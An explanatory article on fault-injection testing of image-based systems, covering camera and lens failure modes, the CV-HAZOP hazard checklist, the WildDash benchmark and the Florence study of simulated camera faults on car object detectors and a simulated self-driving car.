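# Testing image-based systems against camera, lens and lighting faults

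## How a camera can fail and how a program can respond

Some cars brake when software finds a pedestrian in the camera image, factory machines sort parts by the look of their surface, and clinics use software to grade photographs of the eye. These systems all depend on lamps, lenses, image sensors and cables, which can wear out, get dirty or break. Engineers therefore test how the systems handle faults as well as how often they are right on good pictures. In fault injection, engineers deliberately put a fault, or an imitation of its effect, into a system to see how it reacts. Interpreting the results takes some knowledge of where a picture can go wrong on its way to the program and what a good reaction would have been.

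### From light to answer

A camera needs a light source, such as the sun or a lamp. If the lamp goes out, the camera still delivers a picture, but it is black. Wotawa, Klampfl and Jahaj (2021), in *A framework for the automation of testing computer vision systems*, expect this fault in a machine that inspects riblets, structures about 50 micrometres high that reduce the drag on aircraft surfaces. Fog between the scene and the camera scatters the light and reduces the contrast. Dust, mud or water on the outer surface of the lens (lens soiling) puts dark or blurred patches over part of the scene.

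A colour filter sits behind the lens. The cells of an image sensor register only brightness, so manufacturers cover them with a mosaic of tiny filters, normally in the Bayer pattern, which has two green filters, one red and one blue for every square of four cells. Ceccarelli and Secci went through a car camera part by part in *RGB Cameras Failures and Their Effects in Autonomous Driving Applications* and found that the colours come out wrong when the filter fails. The pixel array under the filter turns the light in each cell into a number. Its best-known fault is the dead pixel, a cell that no longer responds to light and leaves a dot at the same spot in every frame.

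An image signal processor is the circuit that turns the camera's raw readings into a finished colour image. Each cell of the sensor measures only one colour, and the processor estimates the other two from neighbouring cells. If it skips this step, called demosaicing, the picture comes out blocky, and greenish because half the cells measure green. The finished image then travels over a data link, where part of it can get lost. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, imitate this by deleting the lower half of a frame. The program that receives the image can also spoil it, for instance by reading the red and blue values in the wrong order, which turns a red stop sign blue.

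By this point every fault appears as wrong values in a grid of numbers, so testers can imitate a cracked lens by changing the numbers. The free toolkit that Possenti and colleagues built has 41 routines for camera faults. All of them alter the finished image, so engineers can use the toolkit without access to a particular camera's raw data. Working on the finished image makes the imitation somewhat less realistic. In a real camera, demosaicing spreads the false reading of a dead cell into the pixels around it, while a dot painted onto the finished image leaves those pixels unchanged. Possenti and colleagues describe their routines as stand-ins for visible symptoms, and they have not yet calibrated the severity levels (graded settings for the strength of a fault) against damaged cameras.

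Similar-looking faults can also have different causes. A picture may be blurred because the lens is out of focus, the car moved during the exposure, or the image signal processor smoothed too much. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, sort such effects by whether they arise in the environment, in the sensor and optics, in image processing, or in transfer. They warn that an object detector that copes with the standard computer-generated blur may still fail on blur from motion or a badly focused lens.

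### Fault, error and failure

Safety engineers distinguish between "fault", "error" and "failure", which are nearly interchangeable in everyday speech. The car industry takes its definitions from ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. As Possenti and colleagues report them, a fault is an abnormal condition that can cause a part or a system to fail. An error is a discrepancy between a computed, observed or measured value and the correct one. A failure occurs when a fault takes effect and ends an intended behaviour. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, applies the same three terms to computing in general and treats faults, errors and failures as the threats to a dependable system.

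In the inspection machine example, the burnt-out lamp is the fault, the near-zero pixel values are the error, and the failure occurs if the machine then passes a worn surface as good. But an error doesn't always lead to a failure. A dead pixel in a patch of empty sky produces an error in every frame and may never cause one.

An error can also occur without a fault. A note in ISO 26262, which the engineering software company Ansys reproduces in its *ISO 26262 Definitions*, allows for errors that arise from unforeseen operating conditions. Low sun shining into a healthy camera is one such condition, and a second standard addresses such cases.

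ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the vocabulary volume of ISO 26262, limits its scope to hazards from malfunctioning equipment. Engineers who apply it assume that the system would be safe if it worked as designed. That is a large assumption for a system that has to make sense of its surroundings, and ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), deals with the cases where it does not hold. It covers systems that are free of faults but still behave dangerously, for example because they cannot perceive the environment correctly or cope badly with variations in sensor input. It leaves out whatever ISO 26262 already covers, and *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, from the standards body ASAM, gives a damaged camera sensor as an example.

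Under this division, ISO 26262 covers a dead pixel or a crashed image signal processor, and ISO 21448 covers mud or glare. The two categories overlap. Possenti and colleagues call their sorting of faults indicative and give the example of a cracked lens (a malfunction) that lets in moisture, which then condenses (an effect of the weather). ISO lists weather and electromagnetic interference under both standards.

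The distinction between a broken component and an outside cause such as mud matters to a manufacturer because it decides which safety analysis applies. It matters much less to the program, which receives an image with a dark patch in either case. Perception researchers therefore commonly use "fault" for both, and tests of image-based systems include both without separating them.

### Flagged, compensated or silently wrong

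A program can respond to a faulty image in three ways. It can flag the problem, reporting through an error message, a warning or a refusal that its input or answer cannot be trusted. It can compensate, correcting for the fault or working around it to give a usable answer. Or it can fail silently, returning a wrong answer without any sign of a problem. Wotawa and colleagues hold that a system should either detect a fault and warn of it or compensate for it.

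Compensation need not restore full performance. Kees, Hoemann and colleagues (2026), in *Image Quality Dependent Degradation for AI Systems*, made a pedestrian detector more cautious on bad pictures. An object detector attaches a confidence score to each thing it finds and discards finds below a threshold, usually a fixed one. The researchers instead computed the threshold from the picture's quality. They measured up to twelve properties of each image, such as brightness, contrast and sharpness, and trained a small neural network to estimate how typical that combination was of the detector's training pictures. From the resulting score L they set

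threshold = ½ + ½ · tanh(0.15 · (L − 33)),

with a cap of 0.7. A picture that scores 33 gets a threshold of 0.5, and one that scores 23 gets about 0.05, so that the detector reports almost anything that might be a person.

One detector found an average of 47.4% of the pedestrians in a frame, up from 42.8% with a fixed threshold of 0.7, while the share of its detections that were correct fell from 99.6% to 98.4%. This is a real gain with a small loss of precision, though the detector still missed more than half the pedestrians in an average frame.

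Possenti and colleagues point out that systems combining a camera with other sensors can compensate for a degraded camera without identifying which sensor is faulty. An unreported fault won't be repaired, so the best response is often to compensate and also report the fault.

Silent failure is the most dangerous kind because later parts of the software act on the faulty result. In an automated car, one part of the software builds a model of the surroundings and another part uses it to choose what to do. Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems’ Perception Capabilities*, stress that the deciding part has to treat the model as true because it has nothing else to check it against. Even a flawless decision procedure can therefore steer the car into an obstacle that is missing from the model. Missed objects are especially hard to catch because, as Kees and colleagues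 observe, a second sensor can verify a detection, but a missing detection goes unnoticed.

The driver can see a crash or a blank screen, and a simple check on the arrival times of frames can catch it. Such checks miss wrong values that look plausible. ISO's vocabulary gives the example of a system that compares two temperature sensors. If they differ by 5 °C or more, the system treats this as a fault and switches to a safe state. If both go wrong in the same way, the difference stays small and the system carries on with false readings. A system detects even impossible values only if someone has written a check for them. Molloy and McDermid mention a medical device that caused two deaths, in part because it did not respond to such values.

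A program crash is the safer outcome only where something else can take over, such as an attentive driver or a second sensor, or where the machine can simply stop. According to Molloy and McDermid, total failure of a camera sensor is now rather rare, but manufacturers have less control over intermittent failures and processing errors. Total failure therefore does not deserve most of the testing.

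### Deciding what counts as a pass

Every test needs a rule for deciding whether the program's response passes, which software engineers call the test oracle. The rule is simple for a clean picture, because someone has labelled it with the right answer. If the picture has a fault, the rule depends on how severe the fault is. A speck of dust on the lens should not change the answer, but a black frame gives the program nothing to base an answer on, so it should refuse to give one.

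Wotawa and colleagues formalize this. They start from a set of test cases (I, x), where I is an image and x the expected answer, and a set of modifications m, such as blurring or darkening. Each modification has a label, similar or not similar. If m is similar, the new test case is (m(I), x), with the same expected answer. Otherwise it is (m(I), err), where the expected answer is an error message. A tester can then generate thousands of cases automatically from one labelled collection.

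The hard part is now the labelling. Somebody has to decide how much blur a picture can have and still count as "similar", and a poor decision distorts the test result. If the limit is too strict, a program fails for correctly reading a badly blurred picture instead of refusing it, and if it is too lax, a sensible refusal counts as a defect.

A general similarity score can mislead when it is used to decide whether a program should answer or refuse. Wotawa and colleagues tried the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images and gives 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are completely different. They ran a ready-made object recogniser on twelve altered pictures. It made no mistakes on a foggy picture that scored only 0.41, but it missed the distant objects in a picture with some changed pixels that scored 0.93. With the threshold at 0.5, the test would have required the recogniser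 to refuse the foggy picture and answer fully on the other. Twelve pictures are too few to show much more than this.

The severity levels built into test tools are no better as a measure. Becker and colleagues show that two tools both offer "Gaussian blur" at levels 1 to 5, but the same level produces a different amount of blur in each. A requirement such as "must withstand level 3" therefore has to name the tool.

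People can instead judge how much corruption is reasonable. *RobustSpring* (2025), a benchmark for programs that estimate motion and depth, asked volunteers to compare a clean frame with three strengths of the same corruption and pick the one that seemed "reasonably" corrupted. Agreement averaged 87%, which supports the strengths that the benchmark uses. But the volunteers judged how the pictures looked, not whether a program could still be expected to work with them. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024) comes closer to that by measuring how well people recognise objects as a picture gets worse. By this measure, networks lag further behind people than earlier tests had suggested, especially on blurred pictures. The measure suits tasks that people do well by eye, but is less useful for a machine that measures grooves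 of 50 micrometres.

A third way is to find the point where the program fails. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, took pictures that a model had recognised and increased blur, noise, compression and loss of resolution in steps until the model first failed to recognise them. This method doesn't show how much degradation a program ought to withstand, because a weaker program gets an easier test. It does identify the pictures that the program cannot handle, which it should flag.

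### Counting the outcomes

Suppose a tester feeds a program 1,000 faulted frames. It answers 700 correctly, flags 180, and answers the other 120 incorrectly without flagging them. The silent failure rate is 120 out of 1,000, or 12%.

Detection coverage is the share of flagged frames among the faulted frames that the program cannot handle correctly. To calculate it, the tester has to find out what the program would have answered on the 180 flagged frames, for example by running them again with the flag switched off. If all 180 answers would have been wrong, the program could not handle 300 frames, and coverage is 180/300 = 60%. If 60 of the 180 would have been right, the program could not handle 240 frames and flagged 120 of them, so coverage is 120/240 = 50%. The other 60 flags were unnecessary.

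The tester also needs a clean baseline, which is the same test run without any fault. If the program flags 20 of 1,000 clean frames, its false alarm rate is 2%. The other rows of the table show how easily a single figure can make a program look better than it is.

| Program | Right | Flagged | Silently wrong | Detection coverage | Silent failure rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
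| The program above | 700 | 180 | 120 | 60% | 12% | 2% |
| Same program, flagging every frame | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Same program, flag switched off | 700 | 0 | 300 | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| A sturdier program | 970 | 18 | 12 | 60% | 1.2% | 2% |

A program that flags everything has perfect coverage but is useless. Kees and colleagues describe this extreme for their detector, which would always report a pedestrian when given a completely corrupted picture, so the car would never set off. A program that never flags raises no false alarms but lets every wrong answer through. The sturdier program has the same coverage as the original and a tenth of its silent failures, because it needs to flag far less often.

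The 12% also depends on which faults the tester chose. A larger share of mild faults among the 1,000 frames would lower it, and a larger share of black frames would probably raise it, with no change to the program. Possenti and colleagues therefore advise reading results from their toolkit as evidence of what a system is sensitive to rather than as safety figures.

When faults are rare, the 2% false-alarm rate makes most flags false. If one frame in 1,000 is faulted, then in a million frames, or a little over nine hours of video at 30 frames a second, the program flags 180 of the 1,000 faulted frames and 19,980 of the 999,000 clean ones. Fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct, and there are about 36 false alarms a minute. People would switch off such a warning, and if the flag triggered the brakes, it would risk causing rear-end collisions. Designers can require a flag to persist over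 several frames before it has any effect, which removes many of the false alarms if they are isolated. That requirement also delays the response to a real fault and can cause the program to miss a fault that lasts only a frame or two.

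## Listing what can go wrong: the CV-HAZOP checklist

Testers who choose faults from memory will mostly pick ones they have met before. Testing every possible picture is impossible. For a small greyscale picture of 640 by 480 pixels, with 256 possible values for each pixel, the number of possible pictures has almost 740,000 digits. Many of them are noise that no working camera would deliver, but the rest are still too many to test.

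In *CV-HAZOP* (2015), Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues at the Austrian Institute of Technology instead proposed drawing up a systematic list of what can go wrong. They borrowed their method from engineers who look for dangers in chemical plants.

### A method from the chemical industry

In a hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP), a group of experts searches a design for things that can go wrong. Trevor Kletz, a safety specialist in the British chemical industry, wrote a guide to the method that the Institution of Chemical Engineers published in 1983. In a chemical plant, the group takes one section at a time, say a pipe, and names the quantities that describe it, such as flow and temperature. It then applies a fixed set of guide words to each quantity. "No" applied to flow means an empty pipe, and "reverse" means liquid running back the way it came. The experts discuss what each combination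 would mean in practice and what would follow.

Failure mode and effects analysis is another way to build such a list. It starts from the ways each part can fail and estimates how likely they are. Zendel and colleagues preferred HAZOP because it works for systems that people initially know little about, and because its guide words give the experts ideas.

CV-HAZOP analyzes the flow of information instead of the flow of fluid through pipes. Light carries information from the scene to the camera, the camera turns it into numbers, and a program extracts an answer. A hazard is anything that causes a loss of information along the way. The checklist puts each hazard under the place where it first arises, so dirt on a lens belongs to the optics even if its effect only becomes visible in the program's answer.

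The team divided the process into seven locations:

- the light sources
- the medium between scene and camera, such as air or fog
- the single object
- several objects together, which can hide or reflect one another
- the camera's optics and mechanics
- the camera's electronics
- the algorithm

Each location has its own parameters, with 52 across all seven locations. The medium's five are transparency, colour spectrum, texture, wave properties such as polarisation, and particles. The team combined each parameter with 17 guide words. Seven are standard in every HAZOP ("no", "more", "less", "as well as", "part of", "reverse" and "other than"), and the team added ten for space and time, such as "close/remote" and "faster/slower".

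That makes 52 × 17 = 884 combinations. The contributors tried to write down a meaning for each one, its consequences and the risk to the system. Some combinations made no sense. For example, "close" and "remote" do not apply to a sensor's electronics. Others had several meanings, so the team ended up with 947 meaningful entries. At least three of the four authors worked on each location, then compared and discussed their results. Experts from Siemens, Heidelberg and the Fraunhofer Society also took part. The analysis took a year.

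Later publications give higher numbers. *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications* (Zendel, 2023), a doctoral thesis that reprints several of the team's papers, reports over 1,000 entries and gives 1,470 for the online version. The list may not have grown by that much, since in 2017 the team still counted 947 meaningful entries although the identification numbers already exceeded 1,300. Neither total is a count of distinct faults. In the online *CV-HAZOP Checklist*, one meaning often takes up several rows, some rows only refer to other rows, and a few contain only the word "MISSING".

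### Three kinds of fault in the list

The table paraphrases four rows of the checklist, with a dirty lens and a broken lens as two versions of lens damage.

| Fault | Row | Location | Guide word + parameter | Meaning | Consequence | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No light source | 0 | Light sources | No + number | There are no light sources | No light is available | The sensor's own noise becomes wrong input |
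| Dirty lens | 916 | Optics | Part of + transparency | Part of the optics is less transparent than expected | Some areas are out of focus | Wrong detections |
| Broken lens | 921 | Optics | Other than + transparency | The transparency is completely different from expected | The scene looks completely different, for example with parts repeated | Strong confusion of the program if the fault goes undetected |
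| Dead sensor | 1186 | Electronics | No + spectral efficiency | The sensor does not respond to light at all | The image is black except for thermal noise | The program cannot detect any objects |

Row 0 covers a scene with no light source. A lamp that is switched off has its own rows, under "no" + "intensity", because other lamps may still be on and the picture may be usable. An inspection machine with four lamps therefore needs a test with one lamp out as well as a test in the dark.

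Neighbouring rows add detail about the dirty lens. Dirt can cast a pattern on the sensor. In a two-camera system, the dirt will very probably lie differently on each lens, which makes it hard for a program to match the two pictures. A crack in the lens can hide part of the scene, and the program can mistake the crack's edges for an object.

The electronics can also fail by producing purely random data. The program may then find nothing or mistake the noise for particles in the air, such as snow.

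A dead sensor, an opaque lens and a dark room all produce much the same black picture. The checklist gives the opaque lens its own rows, and the risks its contributors listed include confusion with complete darkness and a blind sensor that keeps reporting extrapolated data, which could lead to a silent failure. One black test frame can represent all three faults. The repairs differ, so a warning that reports only a black image leaves a technician to find out whether the lamp, the lens or the camera is at fault.

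### Checking the list against depth measurements

The team used stereo vision to test whether the hazards on the list make pictures harder for programs. In stereo vision, a program compares pictures from two cameras side by side. A nearby object shifts more between the two pictures than a distant one, so the program can work out distances from the shifts.

Six experts went through the 947 entries. They dropped 552 as irrelevant to stereo vision and set aside 106 that nobody could judge from the pictures alone, which left 289. They then looked for these hazards in three public collections of test pictures, two of indoor scenes from the Middlebury benchmark and the KITTI collection of road scenes, and outlined each one they found.

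Six stereo programs processed the pictures. The team counted a pixel as wrong if the program's estimate of its shift was off by more than two pixels, and compared the error rate inside the outlines with the rate over whole images. As a control, it measured the error rate in patches of the same size at random positions.

In the extended 2017 version of the experiment, which Zendel reprints, every program had a higher error rate inside the outlines on every collection, with ratios from 1.07 to 2.31. The random patches scored about the same as whole images, so the small size of the marked areas does not explain the difference. A statistical test on the combined results gave a score of 9.64 for marked areas against whole images and 1.10 for random patches against whole images, where anything beyond 1.96 counts as significant. One of the six programs showed no significant difference in any comparison.

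This is good evidence that the marked areas are harder, but weaker evidence that the checklist is the reason they were found. A stereo expert without the list would probably also have marked mirrors and blank walls, and the team did not compare marking with and without it. The KITTI results are also shaky, because their correct answers come from a laser scanner, which has trouble with reflecting, transparent and very dark surfaces. The scanner supplied correct answers for 46% of the pixels overall but only 37% inside the outlines.

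The experiment has a more serious gap in its coverage of camera faults. Most of the hazards that the experts found involved too much or too little light, surfaces without texture, or objects hiding one another. Many effects that arise in the sensor were missing from all three collections. The experiment therefore supports the checklist for difficult scenes but provides little evidence about its value for camera faults.

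### What the test collections lacked

In 2017 Zendel and several co-authors examined these gaps in a paper that the thesis also reprints. They adapted the generic list into 117 hazards specific to stereo vision, each with a description of what an image must show for the hazard to count as present. They then searched for these hazards in five well-known test datasets: Middlebury, KITTI, Sintel, Freiburg and HCI.

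No group contained more than 16 of the 117 hazards. The five groups together contained 48 (41%), and 50 appeared in none of them. The team apparently set aside the other 19 because the experts disagreed, the affected area was too small, or the collection had no correct answers for that area.

The missing hazards include many of the faults that concern camera engineers. None of the collections had an image pair with dried mud on one lens, a visible crack in a lens, one sensor slightly out of focus, or one camera delivering a negative image. A stereo program could do well on all of these tests without ever having been tried with a dirty lens.

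Sintel has more than 1,000 frames with correct answers. The team found that thirteen frames containing hazards separated good programs from bad ones about as well as thirteen random frames did. The hazard frames also gave some indication of why a program failed, which random frames don't because nobody has recorded what is difficult about them.

The paper uses three kinds of test case from ordinary software testing. A positive test case is an input that the program should handle normally. A border case is at the edge of what the program is meant to handle, but should still give a meaningful result. A negative test case is outside what the program is meant to handle, and the program should respond with a defined error, such as marking the affected area as invalid. The paper classes the muddy lens, the cracked lens and the negative image as negative test cases.

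### WildDash and credit for declining

In 2018 the group used the checklist to build WildDash, a collection of road scenes for testing semantic segmentation, in which a program gives each pixel a label such as road, person or car. The scenes come from YouTube dashcam videos filmed all over the world. From about 1,800 candidate frames, the group chose 70 for a public set and 141 for a hidden set that serves as the benchmark. It also added 15 negative test cases to the hidden set.

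The team rated every ordinary frame "none", "low" or "high" for each of ten groups of hazards, including blur, underexposure, particles such as fog or snow, and a smeared or wet windscreen. The benchmark can report a program's score for each level, so a developer can see, for example, how much a smeared windscreen lowers the score.

The negative test cases address a weakness in how benchmarks score programs. Cityscapes, at the time the most widely used benchmark for this task, ignores areas that have no valid label, so a picture made up entirely of such areas doesn't count at all. Zendel points out that in pictures that do count, a program can only gain by guessing, since reporting failure earns nothing. The team's own stereo experiment also favored guessing, because it counted every pixel for which a program gave no answer as wrong.

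The 15 negative cases fall into three groups of five:

- **Altered street scenes:** red and blue channels swapped, black and white, upside down, inverted colours, and a picture cut up and rearranged.
- **Noise and near-empty pictures:** interference in a digital and in an analogue transmission, a black picture with an error text, the noise of a sensor in the dark, and a close-up of a white wall.
- **Unrelated subjects:** clouds, an anthill, an indoor group photo, an aquarium, and a road scene made of toys.

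Several of them imitate what a faulty camera or cable would deliver.

For each pixel, the team accepts either "invalid" or a legitimate label, if there is one. They rejected the simpler rule of accepting only "invalid" because some of these pictures still have sensible answers. For example, a car in an upside-down street scene is still a car. A picture of sensor noise has no legitimate labels, so only "invalid" counts as correct.

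Wotawa and colleagues require a tester to decide for each altered picture whether the program should answer or refuse. The WildDash rule avoids that decision where either response is reasonable, but the score then does not distinguish a program that labels the upside-down street correctly from one that marks it invalid. A program that marked every pixel invalid would get full marks on all 15 cases, though it would lose points on the 141 ordinary frames for declining to label pixels.

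Fifteen pictures are also too few for a precise measurement, since each is almost 7% of the set. A developer can use them to check whether a program can decline at all, but not to estimate its detection coverage.

In 2022 the team published a second version of WildDash, which has over 20 times as many test cases and keeps the negative ones. The team also trained prototype programs to recognise hazards in video, which makes it quicker to find difficult frames. By April 2023 the WildDash website had over 2,100 registered users.

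### Coverage without probabilities

Zendel and colleagues suggest using the checklist to calculate what share of the relevant hazards a test collection covers, such as 70%. The figure is useful for finding gaps, but it gives every hazard the same weight. The stereo list includes a prominent rainbow and a camera between two facing mirrors. Adding pictures of these would raise a collection's coverage as much as adding pictures taken through a muddy lens and a cracked one. The generic list even includes a camera moving so fast that the Doppler effect changes the colours.

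A carmaker that wants to know which tests matter most has to find out elsewhere how often each hazard occurs and how much harm it does. Repair records could help with dirt and cracks, but they would be a poor guide to faults that nobody notices, which lead to silent failures.

Users also have to decide which entries apply to them. In one online copy of the checklist, another team has highlighted image changes it considered unrelated to safety in yellow and entries that did not suit its approach in blue. Zendel's group found that different people can read the same entry in very different ways, so it now recommends agreeing on a single description before anyone searches for pictures.

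Even then, someone has to turn the words into an image. The stereo version of row 916 describes dust or dried mud on one lens that leaves part of the picture out of focus, but not how much mud, where on the lens, or how blurred that part is. The 2017 team suggested that the affected area should fill at least about 1/64 of the picture, but that leaves the strength of the effect open. Two laboratories could therefore both cover row 916 with pictures of very different difficulty. The team recommended a series of pictures in which each hazard gets steadily worse, so that testers can find the point at which a program fails.

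Real photographs rarely come in such series. The WildDash team could not find enough frames to judge every hazard separately, and often could not tell what had caused an effect such as blur, so it merged the hazards into ten groups. None of the groups is for defective sensors, which appear in WildDash only among the negative test cases.

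## Injecting camera failures into car vision: the Florence study and its successors

The WildDash team relied on faults that happened to appear in dashcam videos, so it had hardly any pictures from defective cameras. Ceccarelli and Secci, of the University of Florence, listed the ways a car's front camera can fail, wrote a program that alters good pictures to simulate those failures, and tested six object detectors and a simulated self-driving car on the results. They published a short version in 2020 and the full study in 2022, and other groups have since extended it.

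### Going through the camera part by part

Reliability engineers use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to work out how a product can fail before it does. They list every way each part can fail, called failure modes, and look for each mode's causes and its effects on the whole product. They then rank the modes by risk, which combines how probable a failure is with how much harm it does, and change the design to deal with the worst ones.

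Manufacturers often rank failures by rating the severity, frequency and difficulty of detection of each from 1 to 10 and multiplying the three ratings. A severe failure that is rare but almost impossible to notice (8 × 2 × 10 = 160) then ranks above an equally severe one that is common and obvious (8 × 8 × 1 = 64).

Ceccarelli and Secci applied the method to five components: the lens, the camera body, the Bayer filter, the image sensor and the image signal processor. They then searched the literature for anything they had missed. Of the 26 entries on their list, seven concern only the lens, one concerns only the body, and seven can affect either. Another one concerns the Bayer filter, four the image sensor and six the image signal processor.

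A short notation lists the component, its input and output, and the effect on the camera's output. A dead pixel, for example, is DEAPIX(image sensor, light, raw): altered image. Some failures need two lines, such as condensation, which alters the image when it forms on the lens but can stop the camera from delivering one when it forms inside the body. The paper calls all of these "failures" because a component has stopped doing its job, though they are faults for the program that receives the image.

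Ceccarelli and Secci left out the ranking step because they had no data to estimate the risk of each failure and chose not to invent ratings. Their experiments fill part of the gap by measuring how much a fault harms a program. How often lenses crack or filters fail on real cars is still unknown.

### Turning failures into altered pictures

The software library imitates 15 of the 26 failures. Two more look the same as failures it already covers, because a broken vibration reducer blurs the picture much as a badly focused lens does, and specks on the sensor resemble dirt on the lens. Ceccarelli and Secci dropped the other nine. Electrical overload, a dead image signal processor and water in the camera normally leave no picture to alter. Salt water, heat and sand can have almost any effect. Wind damage and the bright lines that a laser can burn into a sensor seemed too rare. Uncorrected lens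 distortion matters only for wide-angle lenses, and their test pictures were not taken with one.

Most of the lens faults are overlays. To imitate a broken lens, the program goes through four steps:

1. It opens a clean picture of a road.
2. It opens one of 16 stock pictures of scratched glass from ActionVFX, a supplier of film effects.
3. It resizes the scratches to fit and adjusts their brightness where necessary.
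4. It lays them over the road.

Where an overlay is partly transparent, each new pixel is a weighted average of the two pictures:

new value = (1 − a) · road + a · overlay

Here a is the opacity of the overlay. With a = 0.5, a road pixel of 100 under a scratch of 240 becomes 170.

A missing colour filter needs only arithmetic. The program turns the red, green and blue values of each pixel into a single brightness, using the weights from a television standard:

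grey = 0.2989 · red + 0.5870 · green + 0.1140 · blue

Multiplying the values of a brownish pixel (200, 100 and 50) by the channel weights and adding the results gives 59.8 + 58.7 + 5.7, or about 124. The paper's description of the settings mentions only the multiplication, which would leave three separate values of about 60, 59 and 6, a dark olive. The paper describes the result as achromatic, which requires the addition, but anyone who repeats the experiment should check what the code does.

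Each fault has between one and 36 settings, for a total of 130. There are 25 strengths of blur and 36 patterns of dirt, but only one setting each for flare, the missing colour filter and missing demosaicing. Dirt and blur make up nearly half of the 130, so an average over all the settings would depend heavily on those two faults.

### Six detectors on altered road scenes

For the first experiment, Ceccarelli and Secci used pictures from KITTI, the Karlsruhe road scenes that Zendel's group also used in its stereo experiment. Four of the detectors work with one camera: FastBox, SqueezeDet, SqueezeDet+ and a variant of SqueezeDet built on the ResNet50 network. DSGN and Disp R-CNN work with two cameras and estimate each car's position in space (3D) as well as drawing a box around it in the picture (2D). The one-camera detectors received 480 pictures and the two-camera detectors 500, each in a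 clean version and 130 altered ones. For the two-camera detectors, the program altered only one camera's pictures.

The score is average precision for cars, which is the detector's precision averaged over 40 evenly spaced levels of recall. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of the cars that the detector finds. A detection is correct if its box overlaps the labelled box by at least 70%. A detector that finds exactly half the cars with no false detections scores 50%, because it never reaches the upper 20 levels of recall.

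The table gives 2D scores.

| Fault | Four one-camera detectors | DSGN | Disp R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86–89% | 90% | 90% |
| 500 dead pixels | at most 4 points lower | at most 4 points lower | at most 4 points lower |
| Rain on the lens, worst of five overlays | 21–41% | 81% | 71% |
| Uncorrected colour fringes, strongest setting | 1–14% | 29% | 38% |
| No colour filter | below 10% | 3% lower | program stopped |
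| No demosaicing | 0% | program stopped | 89% |

The worst result for dead pixels came from ResNet50, which fell from 88% to 84% when 500 pixels went black. These were about one pixel in a thousand, scattered at random, and usually too few to hide much of a car in these pictures.

The missing colour filter did much more damage, although a grey picture keeps all the outlines and a person could still find the cars easily. Ceccarelli and Secci observe that none of the six detectors had been trained on pictures with altered colours. DSGN may have lost little because its second camera still delivered colour, but Disp R-CNN also had a second camera delivering colour and it stopped running.

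The result for missing demosaicing is harder to interpret. The program splits each pixel into a square of four (one blue, two green, one red), which doubles the width and height of the picture. A real camera that skipped demosaicing would deliver a picture of the normal size. Ceccarelli and Secci attribute the crash and the failed detections to the larger size. Even a correct box in the doubled picture would not match the original label unless it were scaled back, and this mismatch alone could produce a score of zero. The results therefore show mainly that the detectors are designed for pictures of a certain size.

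Colour fringes appear when the image signal processor does not correct for the lens bending each colour slightly differently. At the mildest setting, Disp R-CNN still scored 80% for 2D boxes in the image, but its 3D score dropped from 58% to 2%. It found the cars but put them in the wrong place, and a car's braking system needs the distance as much as the detection. A program that estimates distance by matching two images is likely to make more errors when only one of them has shifted colours.

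The choice of overlay often mattered more than the choice of detector. The ResNet50 detector scored from 21% to 87% across five different rain pictures. Dirt lowered most detectors' scores only slightly on average, but that result is specific to the 36 dirt pictures used and would change with thicker mud. Even harmless changes move the scores a little. Disp R-CNN's 3D score rose from 58% to 63% when a black line ran down the middle of one camera's pictures, so a difference of a few points in the 3D scores means little.

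### Crashes and empty lists

Only the two crashes count as flagged responses. Disp R-CNN crashed on the pictures without a colour filter, and DSGN crashed on those without demosaicing. In a car, other software can notice at once that a program has stopped. However, neither detector had recognised a fault. Each crashed because it could not process the pictures, and the same fault in a format it could process might have gone unflagged.

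All the other losses were silent. The detectors write a text file of boxes for each picture and have no way to report that a picture is unusable. A score of 0% means that the files contained no correct boxes, and an empty file looks exactly like the file for an empty road. The four detectors that scored 0% on the enlarged pictures were therefore more dangerous than DSGN, which crashed, although a table of scores would normally rank a crash below them or leave it out.

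Ceccarelli and Secci also reviewed known remedies. A completely black or white image is easy to detect, and circuits inside the camera can find dead pixels. Nearly every fault on the list has some remedy, but they found no approach that covers them all.

### Driving with a broken camera

Ceccarelli and Secci ran their second experiment in CARLA, an open-source simulator with streets, traffic and pedestrians. They tested an existing driving program that rarely collides and uses one front camera. At each step it receives a 384 × 160 pixel picture and the car's speed. It marks five points along the path ahead, and a simple controller converts them into steering, throttle and braking. Its developers had trained it on pictures with missing pixels, blur, noise and altered colours, so its training partly covered several of the faults.

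The car drove 50 straight routes, 50 with one turn and 50 longer ones through the town. It drove all 150 once with clean pictures and once under each of 17 fault settings, which makes 2,700 runs, or about 80 hours of simulated driving. The 50 other vehicles and 30 pedestrians started from the same places each time. A run failed if the car collided with anything or took longer than the trip would take at an average of 10 km/h, which is three minutes for 500 metres.

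With clean pictures the car had four collisions, all on the longer routes. It had five with a single dead pixel in the corner and six with faint stripes across the picture (banding), differences too small to be meaningful in 150 runs. Black pictures, strong blur, noise, condensation and a broken lens gave the worst results. The broken lens result is surprising because the six detectors had worked well with most of the scratched-glass overlays. But the driving program used much smaller pictures for a different task, and Ceccarelli and Secci tested it with only one of the 16 overlays. Collisions happened mostly in turns. On straight stretches the program could usually still avoid the vehicle in front.

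Some runs with a completely black picture succeeded because the car drove straight ahead and, if the route was straight and clear, reached the destination in time. To pass the test, the car only had to arrive without a collision.

A car that noticed the black picture and stopped would have run out of time, and the same rule would have counted the run as a failure. Under the rule that Wotawa and colleagues formalized, the system should respond to a black picture with an error message, so every run in which the car arrived blind would have failed. A simulator could apply that rule by passing a run if the car makes a controlled stop and gives a warning whenever the picture is too poor to drive by.

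A few timeouts also occurred because the car stopped correctly for a crossing vehicle and then never started again. The two rankings of the faults differ mostly because faults that cause many timeouts lower the success rate without raising the number of collisions.

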